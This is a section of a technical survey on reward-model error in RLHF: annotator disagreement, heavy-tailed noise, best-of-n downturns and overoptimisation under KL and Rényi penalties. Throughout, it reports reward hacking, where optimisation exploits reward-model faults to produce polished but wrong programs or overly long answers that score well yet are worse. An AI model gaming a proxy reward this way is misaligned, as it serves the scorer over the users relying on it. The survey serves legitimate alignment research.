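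Testing which noise model fits requires strong preferences, because the models hardly differ on close pairs. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) describes Bradley–Terry and probit as often the most accurate choices when the options are close in value, but this doesn't establish how heavy the tails are. One test uses three answers, a, b and c. If people prefer a to b 90% of the time and b to c 90% of the time, they should prefer c to a 0.5% of the time under normal noise, 1.2% under Gumbel noise and 5.1% under Cauchy noise. Distinguishing Cauchy from Gumbel noise would take well over a hundred labels comparing a with c, and distinguishing Gumbel from normal noise would take about a thousand.

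A share near 5% would still be ambiguous, because Gumbel noise with 5% random flips would give 5.3%. A longer chain can separate this explanation from Cauchy noise. With ten such steps between the best and worst answers, about 1% of labels would favour the worse answer under Cauchy noise, compared with 5% under Gumbel noise with random flips.

### What panels of annotators reveal

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several annotators compared each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs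 and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

Datasets built for narrower tasks also show a lot of disagreement. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), where annotators judged how AI agents handled private information, two annotators chose the same answer 78.1% of the time. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose from four labels for each item. All three chose the same label for 39% of items and three different labels for 8%.

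Average agreement does not determine the tail. Ignoring ties, the 78.1% agreement rate would arise if 87.5% of people favoured the better answer in every pair, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.9. It would also arise if 56% of pairs were unanimous and the rest evenly split, but then more than half of the fitted score differences would have no finite value. Telling these cases apart requires many labels on each pair. No published study appears to have measured the tail of disagreement directly.

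The Community Alignment dataset, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to what such a study would need. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Zhang and colleagues also found that panels can agree simply because the answers are alike. When a model sampled four answers in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

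### Chance, taste and bias

Annotators can disagree because they make mistakes or because they have lasting differences in what they want. Zhang, Wang and colleagues manually examined samples of response pairs on which annotators disagreed, and attributed more than three quarters of the disagreements to factors such as response length, technical level or an unclear prompt. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Such differences would remain even if every annotator were perfectly careful.

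Repeated ratings by the same person help separate that person's inconsistency from disagreement between people. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for annotators who had rated nearly identical items more than once on a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations, 19.9% of these repeats differed by at least 15 points. The figure was 35.7% in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, though the matching prompts there were less alike. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. A 100-point scale cannot produce a truly heavy tail, but these gaps show that one person's noise can span most of the scale.

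In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators also rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If the link between inconsistency and lower harm ratings is real, collecting more labels from the same kind of annotators will not remove the bias.

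In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), annotators' general strictness accounted for 29.1% of the variance in ratings of AI-written emoji sequences, and their reactions to particular sentences accounted for 22.9%, while 32.6% was unexplained. Comparing two outputs for the same sentence cancels the first two sources of variance, which is an advantage over rating them. The study had only three annotators, and removing any one of them could change which system ranked first.

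*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated the reliability of each MultiPref annotator and found an average of 0.646, with a long tail of annotators below 0.4. It attributes this tail mainly to annotators who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. Even if those annotators were poor, a long tail of poor annotators would not be the same as a heavy tail of scores.

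Reward models do not reliably give smaller score differences to pairs that divide annotators, although the Bradley–Terry model implies that they should. This is partly because developers often keep only the majority vote, which makes a three-to-one split look unanimous. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues found the same problem when they trained on every label. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, training on every label instead of the majority vote lowered the average predicted probability of the preferred answer from 0.79 to 0.67. Yet under both methods, the size of the score difference identified divided pairs slightly worse than chance. The extra labels made score differences smaller overall, but not smaller for divided pairs than for other pairs.

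### Averaging over groups hides rare, severe harm

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training on pooled data from people with different preferences, given unlimited comparisons of random pairs, ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability of being preferred to another answer. This is equivalent to ranking answers by their average percentile in each person's own ranking. A person's lowest-ranked answer therefore counts the same whether they mildly dislike it or it would ruin their life.

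Suppose answer a leaves 99 people in 100 better off by 1 point than answer b would, and leaves the other person worse off by 1,000. Choosing a lowers average quality by about 9 points, but 99% of people prefer it, so a reward model fitted to this pair scores it about 4.6 points higher. If the harm to the one person grows to a million points, the score difference stays the same but the loss in average quality grows to about 10,000 points, and the model's error grows with it.

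Pooled comparisons can hide a heavy lower tail in true quality, so the errors can be heavy-tailed even when the scores look light-tailed. Optimisation would also favour the harmful answers in that tail, because most people like them.

Least-squares regression on numerical ratings recovers the average rating, which understates the harm because a scale from 1 to 5 does not let people report it in full. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Under mild conditions, the order learned from comparisons does match the order of average values when individual differences follow the same distribution for every answer, so ordinary noise of equal size need not distort the ranking.

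As a remedy, they propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. They tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which combines judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Differences between answers explained 89% of the estimated variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two together. The model's predictions therefore revealed the conflict between the two criteria, even though its input didn't include which question annotators were answering. On prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, one version of the model ranked the harmful answer higher 32% of the time when it used average scores. Using the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution instead reduced this to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

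### Uncertain scores in the KL-penalised objective

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, work out which single number should replace an uncertain score r in the KL-penalised objective. They derive two candidates:

optimistic: β·log E[exp(r/β)]

pessimistic: −β·log E[exp(−r/β)]

These averages are over the possible scores of one answer, while the constant Z is an average over the base policy's answers. The optimistic version comes from exponential tilting, because averaging the factor exp(r/β) over the possible values of r has the same effect as using the optimistic value as a known score.

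For the pessimistic version, Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who replaces the believed distribution p of the score with a less favourable one, Q. The adversary pays β for each nat of divergence and so minimises

E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p)

The solution, Q(r) ∝ p(r)·exp(−r/β), tilts p towards low scores, and the minimum is the pessimistic value. If r is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the optimistic value is μ + σ²/(2β) and the pessimistic value is μ − σ²/(2β).

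A heavy upper tail makes the optimistic value infinite for every β, because E[exp(r/β)] is infinite. A single answer with such a distribution leaves the objective without a finite maximum. Very high possible scores hardly affect the pessimistic value, because exp(−r/β) is close to zero when r is large. At β = 1, an answer that has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring 100 and otherwise scores 0 has an optimistic value of about 86 and a pessimistic value of about 0.000001.

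With an ensemble of K equally weighted reward models, the pessimistic value exceeds the lowest model's score by at most β·log K. If nine of ten models give an answer 100 points and the tenth gives it 0, the average score is 90 but the pessimistic value at β = 1 is 2.3. An exploit must therefore get a high score from every model, which is possible when the models share the same faults.

Hahami and colleagues recommend the normal formula, μ − σ²/(2β), as the default for small ensembles, because the shape of the distribution cannot be estimated from a few models. The formula loses the protection against a heavy upper tail, since unusually high scores increase σ² and lead to a large deduction. In the example with ten models, it gives −410, far below the lowest score. With a power-law upper tail of infinite variance, it gives minus infinity, although the exact pessimistic value is finite.

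The exact pessimistic value also fails when the lower tail is heavy, because it is minus infinity for every β. For heavy-tailed uncertainty, Hahami and colleagues suggest conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst fixed share of outcomes, such as the lowest 5%. This is finite whenever the lower tail has a finite mean. A fixed percentile, such as the one Siththaranjan and colleagues used, is finite for any distribution but does not depend on how bad the outcomes below it are.

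## Best-of-n experiments on fixed pools of answers

Researchers can test best-of-n at many values of n without sampling afresh for each one. They generate a pool of K answers to every problem, score each answer with a reward model, and check which answers are correct. On a random subset of n answers, best-of-n returns the answer ranked j-th from the bottom if the subset contains it and takes its other n − 1 members from the j − 1 answers below it. Average quality at n is therefore

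V̂ₙ = Σ [C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n)]·v₍ⱼ₎, for j = n to K

where v₍ⱼ₎ is the quality of the answer at rank j and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula averages over every possible subset, so it adds no simulation noise, and one pool gives results for every n up to K.

When n is close to K, the result for each problem depends on very few answers. A random subset of n answers contains the pool's top-scoring answer with probability n/K, and at n = K the result is the quality of that answer. With 500 problems and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error at n = K is about 2 percentage points.

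### Simulated scores

Gui and colleagues began with simulations, in which they could choose the error distribution. They combined three distributions of quality, nine kinds of error and six correlations between score and quality, from 0.5 to 0.95. For each of the 162 combinations, they drew 20,000 pools of 512 answers. They counted a downturn only if average quality peaked before n = 512 and a 95% confidence interval for the drop after the peak excluded zero.

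The next table covers their main settings, where quality is uniform with a standard deviation of 1.

| Error | Downturns by n = 512 | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 of 6 | still rising |
| Laplace | 0 of 6 | mostly level |
| Student-t with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom | 24 of 24 | – |
| Student-t with 10 degrees of freedom | 0 of 6 | mostly no clear direction |
| Student-t with 30 degrees of freedom | 0 of 6 | still rising |
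| Normal, proportional to quality | 0 of 6 | still rising |

Average quality must eventually return to the base average in all the Student-t rows, but its advantage over that average shrinks only like n^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At n = 512 this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but still 0.81 for ν = 30. With ν = 30, it would take about 10³² samples for the factor to fall to 0.08. An error with ν = 30 is heavy-tailed by definition but behaves like a light-tailed one at any practical n.

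A higher correlation delayed the decline in quality and made it smaller. With ν = 2.5, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the decline from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations. With ν = 6 and a correlation of 0.95, quality peaked at n = 128 and then fell by only 0.02 standard deviations.

The worst results came from normal errors that varied more among worse answers. In 12 further settings, Gui and colleagues made the spread of the errors either rise or fall with quality. When the spread rose with quality, all six curves were still climbing at n = 512. When it fell with quality, four of the six curves peaked between n = 4 and n = 32 and then dropped by 0.6 to 1.9 standard deviations. The largest drop left best-of-n worse than picking an answer at random. In one of these four settings, the score ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

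### Mathematics problems with 256 answers each

To test on real answers, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 and the 1,319 school problems in GSM8K. Three Skywork-Reward-V2 models and Tulu-3 8B scored each answer once with the question and once without, which gave 16 curves across the two datasets.

None of the eight curves with questions had a confirmed downturn, although the intervals do not rule out small ones. Tulu's accuracy on MATH-500 was 0.5 points lower at n = 256 than at its peak at n = 64, with an interval from a 2.2-point fall to a 1.2-point gain.

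The one clear failure occurred when Tulu scored MATH-500 answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6.0 points by n = 256, with an interval of 3.2 to 8.8. The top 1% of answers by score were correct 3.1 points less often than the average answer. When the questions were included, the top 1% were correct 5.4 points more often than average.

The missing questions do not fully explain this. The fall was 0.8 points when the researchers replaced each question with "[Question omitted]" and 1.0 points when they attached the wrong question to each answer, and neither fall was statistically significant. The answer-only format also put the answer in the user's message, so Tulu may have failed partly because of the unusual layout.

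The failure involved a large share of the pool, not just a few extreme outliers. By the exact calculation, the best n was 3, which means that higher scores stopped indicating better answers near the 75th percentile. High-scoring answers in this condition were shorter than the rest and less likely to contain a marked final answer, which rules out a simple preference for length. Tulu ranked GSM8K answers slightly less accurately still when it saw them without questions, but best-of-n accuracy fell by only 0.2 points in that condition.

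### Sixty-five pairs of task and reward model

Gui and colleagues also analysed public data from PPE, a benchmark for reward models. The data cover five tasks and include 32 answers to each prompt, written by one of four language models. They evaluated 13 reward models on each task and compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers with the average accuracy. The top four were less accurate than average in six of the 65 pairs of reward model and task, all on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems.

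| Reward model on MBPP+ | Pairs ranked correctly | Best n | Fall in accuracy by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling 7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |

Only Eurus met the strict definition of a downturn after an initial gain. The four models with a best n of 1 ranked correct programs below incorrect ones more than half the time, so even a second sample lowered accuracy. Kwa and colleagues had studied the reward model Starling 7B, and its scores on Llama's text had looked light-tailed to them. Evidently, a light upper tail in one setting does not guarantee that best-of-n will work in another.

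The high-scoring incorrect programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs, and more of them had valid syntax, documentation and explanatory text. The result also depended on which model wrote the programs. The four programs that Eurus scored highest were 13 points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 13 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did. All six reward models showed this kind of reversal, so test results from one base policy may not hold for another.

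The count of six depends slightly on how many top answers the comparison uses. With the top two, one pair on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, also becomes negative. With the top eight, Eurus becomes slightly positive.

### Means and variances in pools of 10,000

Yano and colleagues used much larger pools. They used six reward models to score an existing dataset of 10,000 answers to each problem, covering 2,878 combinations of problem and language model in mathematics, formal proof and competitive programming.

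They report means and variances for 18 combinations of reward model and dataset. Correct answers had the higher mean in all 18, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. If scores are normally distributed, this pattern makes accuracy rise at first and then fall to zero as n grows. The last column of the next table gives n\* from their formula, the approximate n at which the best incorrect answer scores as high as the best correct one.

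| Answers and reward model | Mean: correct, incorrect | Variance: correct, incorrect | Implied n\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH by Llama 3 8B, RAMO | −2.1, −3.2 | 2.0, 4.3 | 4 |
| GSM8K by Llama 3 8B, RAMO | −2.8, −4.0 | 0.49, 1.4 | 22 |
| GSM8K by Llama 3 8B, Skywork Qwen3 8B | 6.4, 2.5 | 2.2, 7.5 | 125 |
| MATH by Llama 3 8B, Skywork Qwen3 8B | 8.3, 4.7 | 7.1, 12 | 25,000 |
| MATH by Pythia 12B, Skywork Qwen3 8B | −0.78, −5.2 | 19, 20 | over 10³⁰⁰ |
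| MATH by Llama 3 8B, Skywork Qwen3 4B | 17, 11 | 35, 22 | none |

The same variance pattern can therefore imply a crossover after four samples or one that nobody will ever reach.

Variance is also an imperfect measure of the upper tail, because low scores contribute to it as much as high ones. The scores of incorrect answers were skewed towards low values in 12 of the 18 combinations, including all six on GSM8K. Some of their extra variance thus came from very low scores, which best-of-n never selects. For MATH answers by Pythia 12B scored by Skywork Qwen3 8B, a normal curve passed a goodness-of-fit test on only 9% of the incorrect-answer distributions, compared with 41% for a skewed normal curve.

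### Why one study warns of reward hacking and the other finds little

Yano and colleagues found that incorrect answers had a lower mean and a larger variance than correct ones in 71% of individual problems. They take such patterns as possible evidence that reward hacking is frequent in practice. Gui and colleagues, whose study differs in several ways, confirmed only one downturn in 65 public pairs.

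| | Gui and colleagues | Yano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | mathematics, science, general knowledge, instructions, short programs | mathematics, formal proofs, contest programs |
| Language models | Qwen2.5 7B and four others | several, including the weaker Pythia 12B |
| Reward models | 4 on their own pools, 13 on public data | 6 |
| Largest n | 256 on their own pools, 32 on public data | 8,192 |
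| Warning sign | a confirmed fall in average accuracy | a pattern of means and variances on each problem |

The criterion explains much of the gap. The variance pattern predicts a fall only as n grows without limit, and only for normal scores. Yano and colleagues found that accuracy over all problems kept rising up to n = 8,192 for the four reward models in the next table. Accuracy fell in a subset of problems that they label as cases of reward hacking.

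| Reward model | All problems: n = 32, 256, 8,192 | Hacking subset: n = 32, 256, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6%, 35.1%, 37.3% | 15.8%, 16.3%, 3.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 33.1%, 35.4%, 37.5% | 25.2%, 25.9%, 17.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 33.5%, 36.4%, 39.5% | 15.7%, 16.2%, 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B RM-RB2 | 31.5%, 33.0%, 34.3% | 19.0%, 18.0%, 5.7% |

The range of n explains most of the rest. Even in the hacking subset, accuracy at n = 256 was within about a percentage point of its value at n = 32. An experiment that stopped at n = 256, as the longest one by Gui and colleagues did, would have missed nearly all of the fall in accuracy.

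The size of the eventual fall is less certain. Yano and colleagues do not state how they chose the subset of problems, and if they picked problems on which accuracy fell, the selection produces part of the decline. The results at the largest sample sizes also depend on very few answers. If answers are drawn without replacement, a problem's top-scoring answer has a 41% chance of being in a sample of 4,096 and an 82% chance of being in one of 8,192. When that answer is wrong, its presence alone would reduce accuracy by a factor of about 3.3 between those two sizes. For the smallest Skywork model, accuracy on the subset of problems fell by a factor of 2.8. One overrated answer per problem could account for most of this, and the top-scoring answer in a fresh pool for the same problem might be correct.

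The choice of reward model matters too. Hsu and colleagues tested best-of-n on GSM8K, MATH and parts of the MMLU knowledge test with four reward models, including a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant. They report that accuracy had typically started to fall by n = 1,024.

### Predicting results from less data

Aouad and colleagues studied how the best result optimisation can reach depends on the amount of preference data. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. For each trained model, they measured the average gold score of the best-of-n answers from their pools of 8,192 answers to new prompts, and recorded the highest average across values of n.

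Their theory treats the quality of every possible answer as an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which a fraction p are suitable for a given prompt. The data can reveal nothing about any other answer, so the gain cannot exceed what the best of about 2pM normal draws would provide. Together with the KL limit for normal scores, this gives

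gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

Increasing the KL divergence beyond about log(pM) therefore brings no further benefit, so in best-of-n, n should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The peak gold score was nearly linear in √(log M). For the smallest reward model, the fit had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.80 for √M and 0.57 for M. Exponential tilting on the same pools gave almost the same results as best-of-n. With noisy labels, R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963.

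The data barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, because the two functions are nearly linearly related over this range of M. Log M had an R² of 0.990 for the smallest model and fitted slightly better than √(log M) with noisy labels. The experiment also does not exclude a mild power-law tail in quality. Under the same argument, a tail exponent of 10 would make the gain grow like M^(1/10), which has an R² of about 0.985 with √(log M) over this range. Every test answer was new, so the reward models must have generalised from the answers they were trained on, which the theory does not account for. The fit therefore supports the shape of the curve more than the theory's explanation for it.

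Li and colleagues forecast the best of n scores from a few samples by assuming a normal tail, and their forecasts depend heavily on that assumption when n is large. Suppose a normal and an exponential tail agree at the 80th and 99th percentiles. The score exceeded by one answer in a thousand is then 3.1 standard deviations above the mean for the normal tail and 3.5 for the exponential one. For one answer in a million, the figures are 4.8 and 6.9. Even an accurate forecast of the best score would not show whether the answer with that score was good.

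Gui and colleagues proved that a pool of answers cannot determine how best-of-n performs when n exceeds the pool's size. For example, a reward model might give its highest scores to wrong answers, but only in the top 0.01% of its ranking. This fault would lower accuracy by at most 2.5 points at n = 256, which is hard to detect with 500 problems, but by up to 63 points at n = 10,000. Fits such as those of Aouad and Li can extend a curve past the measured range only by assuming that no such fault exists.

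### Alternatives to taking the highest score

Several selection rules choose an answer at random from the n samples, with weights that increase with the score. *Soft best-of-n* uses the exponential weights of the KL-penalised objective. *Inference-time pessimism* uses the linear weights that a chi-squared penalty produces. *Best-of-Tails*, the method of Hsu and colleagues, adjusts between these two weightings for each prompt. The table shows how much more weight each rule gives to an answer scoring 1 than to an answer scoring 0.5, when scores lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1.

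| Rule | Weight of an answer with score U | Preference for 1 over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n | exp(U/β) | 148 to 1 |
| Best-of-Tails, typical prompt | (1 + U/(2β))² | 2.9 to 1 |
| Inference-time pessimism | 1 + U/β | 1.8 to 1 |

At this β, the pessimistic rule gives the top answer at most 11 times the weight of the worst one, so extra samples soon stop making a difference. In experiments by Hsu and colleagues, accuracy under pessimism levelled off early, while plain and soft best-of-n reached higher proxy scores and then lost accuracy. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than pessimism and did not lose it later. The methods ranked similarly on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended prompts where another reward model stood in for true quality.

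Best-of-Tails becomes more pessimistic when the scores have a "heavy tail". Hsu and colleagues use this term for many answers crowded near the maximum score, not for rare scores far above the rest. Caution is reasonable when answers are crowded together, because tiny score differences determine which one plain best-of-n selects. However, the rule can fail to detect an ordinary outlier. If one answer out of 1,024 scores 0.5 and all the others score about 0.01, the estimated tail index κ is about 0.02. This is well below the midpoint of 0.1 that they used on AlpacaFarm, so the rule moves towards soft best-of-n and favours the outlier more strongly.

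Yano and colleagues still select the highest-scoring answer but try to stop sampling in time, without using correctness labels. After at least 32 samples, their rule fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores and treats the component with the higher mean as the correct answers. This assumption held in 89% of cases. The rule stops sampling if the lower component has the larger variance and the estimated n\* is no greater than the number of samples so far. Stopping before a late recovery, the more harmful mistake, was possible in only 1.4% of cases.

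With a planned n of 8,192, the rule saved 21% to 32% of the samples for the four reward models in the table of accuracies. Overall accuracy changed by −0.1 to +0.7 points. In the hacking subset, accuracy rose by 2 to 6 points but stayed far below its level at n = 32, so the rule usually stopped too late. This is expected when n\* is well above the best n.

Capping n using labelled answers addresses this more directly. Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each of the 65 public pairs into two halves. If the top four answers were worse than average on one half, they found the best n on that half and applied it to the other. Otherwise, they kept n = 32. For comparison, they tested soft best-of-n with weights based on ranks instead of scores and a strength chosen on the same labelled half.

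| Rule | Gain over best-of-32, all 65 pairs | Gain on the six failing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cap on n | 0.85 points | 9.2 points |
| Soft best-of-n on ranks | 0.68 points | 9.2 points |

Essentially all of the cap's average gain came from the six failing pairs. Four of these pairs had a best n of 1 and contributed about 80% of the gain, so the main benefit came from not using the reward model at all. Soft selection did as well as the cap on the six pairs but lost about 0.2 points on the others. The difference between the cap and soft selection over all 65 pairs was not statistically significant.

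Ordinary pairwise ranking accuracy would have identified nearly the same cases as the accuracy of the top four answers. Nine of the 130 halves had a cap that clearly helped on the other half, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA. Top-four accuracy distinguished these nine from the rest with an AUC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and pairwise ranking accuracy had an AUC of 0.97. The spread of the highest scores, which requires no labels, had an AUC of only 0.36, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.59, so on these data the shape of the score distribution did not usefully predict where best-of-n would fail.

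## Training experiments: KL penalties, other divergences and bounded rewards

Best-of-n can only choose from a fixed pool of answers that the base policy has already written, whereas each training update changes which answers the policy writes next. The result of training depends on the reward model, the penalty and the learning algorithm together, and their effects are often hard to separate in experiments.

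### The 2022 overoptimisation study

Most of these experiments follow the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project instead. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), and measured the results with the gold model.

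Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d·(A − B·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(A − B·log d)

The constants A and B differ between the two methods and vary with the size of the proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-n curve returns to its starting value at 4 times the KL divergence where it peaks, and the reinforcement learning curve at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10 nats.

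Larger proxy reward models raised the peak gold score and delayed its decline. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The gold score of a policy with 6 billion parameters rose less than that of one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues did most of their training runs without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the initial policy, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At a given divergence, penalised runs reached higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also discourages large steps away from the most recent policy, and this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than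 the explicit penalty.

Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. A policy can change in many ways that increase divergence without affecting the score, so policies with equal divergence may have been optimised by different amounts. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores.

### Why quality fell although scores look light-tailed

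Gao and colleagues noticed that independent, normally distributed errors could not explain the fall. Kwa and colleagues, whose own measurements looked light-tailed, thought the more likely explanation was that error and quality were dependent, but heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models remained possible.

Gao and colleagues' 2022 study gives evidence against a power-law distribution of proxy scores. They report that the scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, as normally distributed scores would. Between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000, the gain from best-of-n should grow by a factor of 1.3 if scores are normal, 1.6 if they are exponential and 4.3 if they follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 3. The results do not distinguish normal from exponential scores, because no formula fitted the proxy scores well and extrapolations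 were too low.

Limited data is another possible explanation. In Aouad and colleagues' model, answers outside the comparison data have average quality, however highly the proxy scores them. The gold score would then level off, or fall back towards the base average if the proxy favoured unfamiliar answers, but it would not fall below that average.

Independent errors have the same limitation. Yet training sometimes makes answers much worse than the base policy's. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on raw reward-model scores. After one pass through the data, the trained model's length-adjusted win rate against the model it started from was 0.1%. Its proxy score kept rising as its win rate fell, which suggests that the reward model scored its answers too highly, not just that training broke down.

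The answers had also become more than twice as long. In other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, OpenAI had seen optimised policies write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. If a reward model has learned that longer answers are better, extreme length produces both a large error and a worse answer. Kwa and colleagues had in mind this kind of dependence between error and quality, which can occur without a heavy tail. This dependence is the best-supported explanation, although heavy-tailed errors could add to the damage.

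Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods such as DPO and measures quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL fitted about as well as the 2022 formula, so the shape of the curve gives little information about its cause.

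### Training on artificially heavy-tailed rewards

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the choice of divergence matters when rewards are heavy-tailed. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) to train a Qwen2.5-1.5B policy that had been fine-tuned on chat conversations. The proxy reward model had 0.5 billion parameters and was trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. The gold reward model was a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2.

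Since the proxy's scores looked light-tailed, the researchers stretched them. They first standardised each score r, using the mean and spread of scores on 256 prompts answered by the reference policy. They then replaced it with

sign(r)·|r|^κ, for κ = 1, 6, 8 or 10

This transformation keeps the order of the scores but lengthens both tails. The experiments used a penalty on the Rényi divergence from the reference policy, with β = 1 throughout and every integer order from 1 (the KL divergence) to 10. Each run lasted up to 1,500 steps, with four answers per prompt and regular tests on 128 held-out prompts.

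Under the KL penalty, the stretched rewards led to overoptimisation. As the policy moved away from the reference, the proxy score generally kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then collapsed. The two scores separated more clearly as κ increased. With divergence penalties of orders 2 to 10, the gold score rose and then levelled off at every κ.

### Scale, penalty strength and the gold model

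The results fit the theory that higher-order Rényi penalties restrain heavy-tailed rewards. But the experiments change several things at once, including the scale of the rewards.

| Exponent κ | Reward for a score of 1 | For 2 | For 3 | Standard deviation if the original scores are standard normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 64 | 729 | 102 |
| 8 | 1 | 256 | 6,561 | 1,424 |
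| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 25,588 |

With κ = 8, the standard deviation is more than 1,400 times as large but β stays at 1, so relative to the spread of the rewards, the penalty is as weak as it would be with β = 0.0007 on the original scores. At κ = 1, β = 1 is a strong penalty. If the scores were standard normal, the optimal policy would raise the average score by 1 and have a KL divergence of only 0.5 nats from the reference policy, which may be too little for overoptimisation to appear. A fairer comparison would divide the stretched rewards by their standard deviation, or run κ = 1 with a much smaller β.

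Standard GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation within each group, which would remove this difference in scale. It would also remove most of the heavy tail, because no answer in a group of four can have a normalised reward above 1.73. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether their version does this, so either the experiment changed the effective strength of the penalty, or the division shrank the extreme rewards before the training algorithm used them.

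The stretching would still matter after such a division. For a group with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, the normalised rewards without stretching are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. With κ = 8, they are 1.73, −0.57, −0.58 and −0.59, so training discourages the second-best answer almost as strongly as the worst.

The comparison between divergences has a similar problem, because β = 1 is a stricter penalty at order 10 than at order 1. The Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises. If a policy shifts a normal distribution of scores without changing its spread, the order-10 divergence is ten times the KL divergence, so a KL penalty with β = 10 would restrain that shift equally. The 2022 study found that a stricter KL penalty acts like early stopping, so the higher-order runs might have avoided the collapse only because their policies changed less.

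Zhang and colleagues also plot the gold score against the proxy score. As the proxy score increases, the gold score rises and then falls under a KL penalty, but it keeps rising under higher-order divergences over the range those runs covered. This is only partial evidence that the type of divergence matters, because the higher-order runs did not reach the proxy scores at which the KL runs collapsed. Trying several values of the penalty coefficient β at each order would settle the question.

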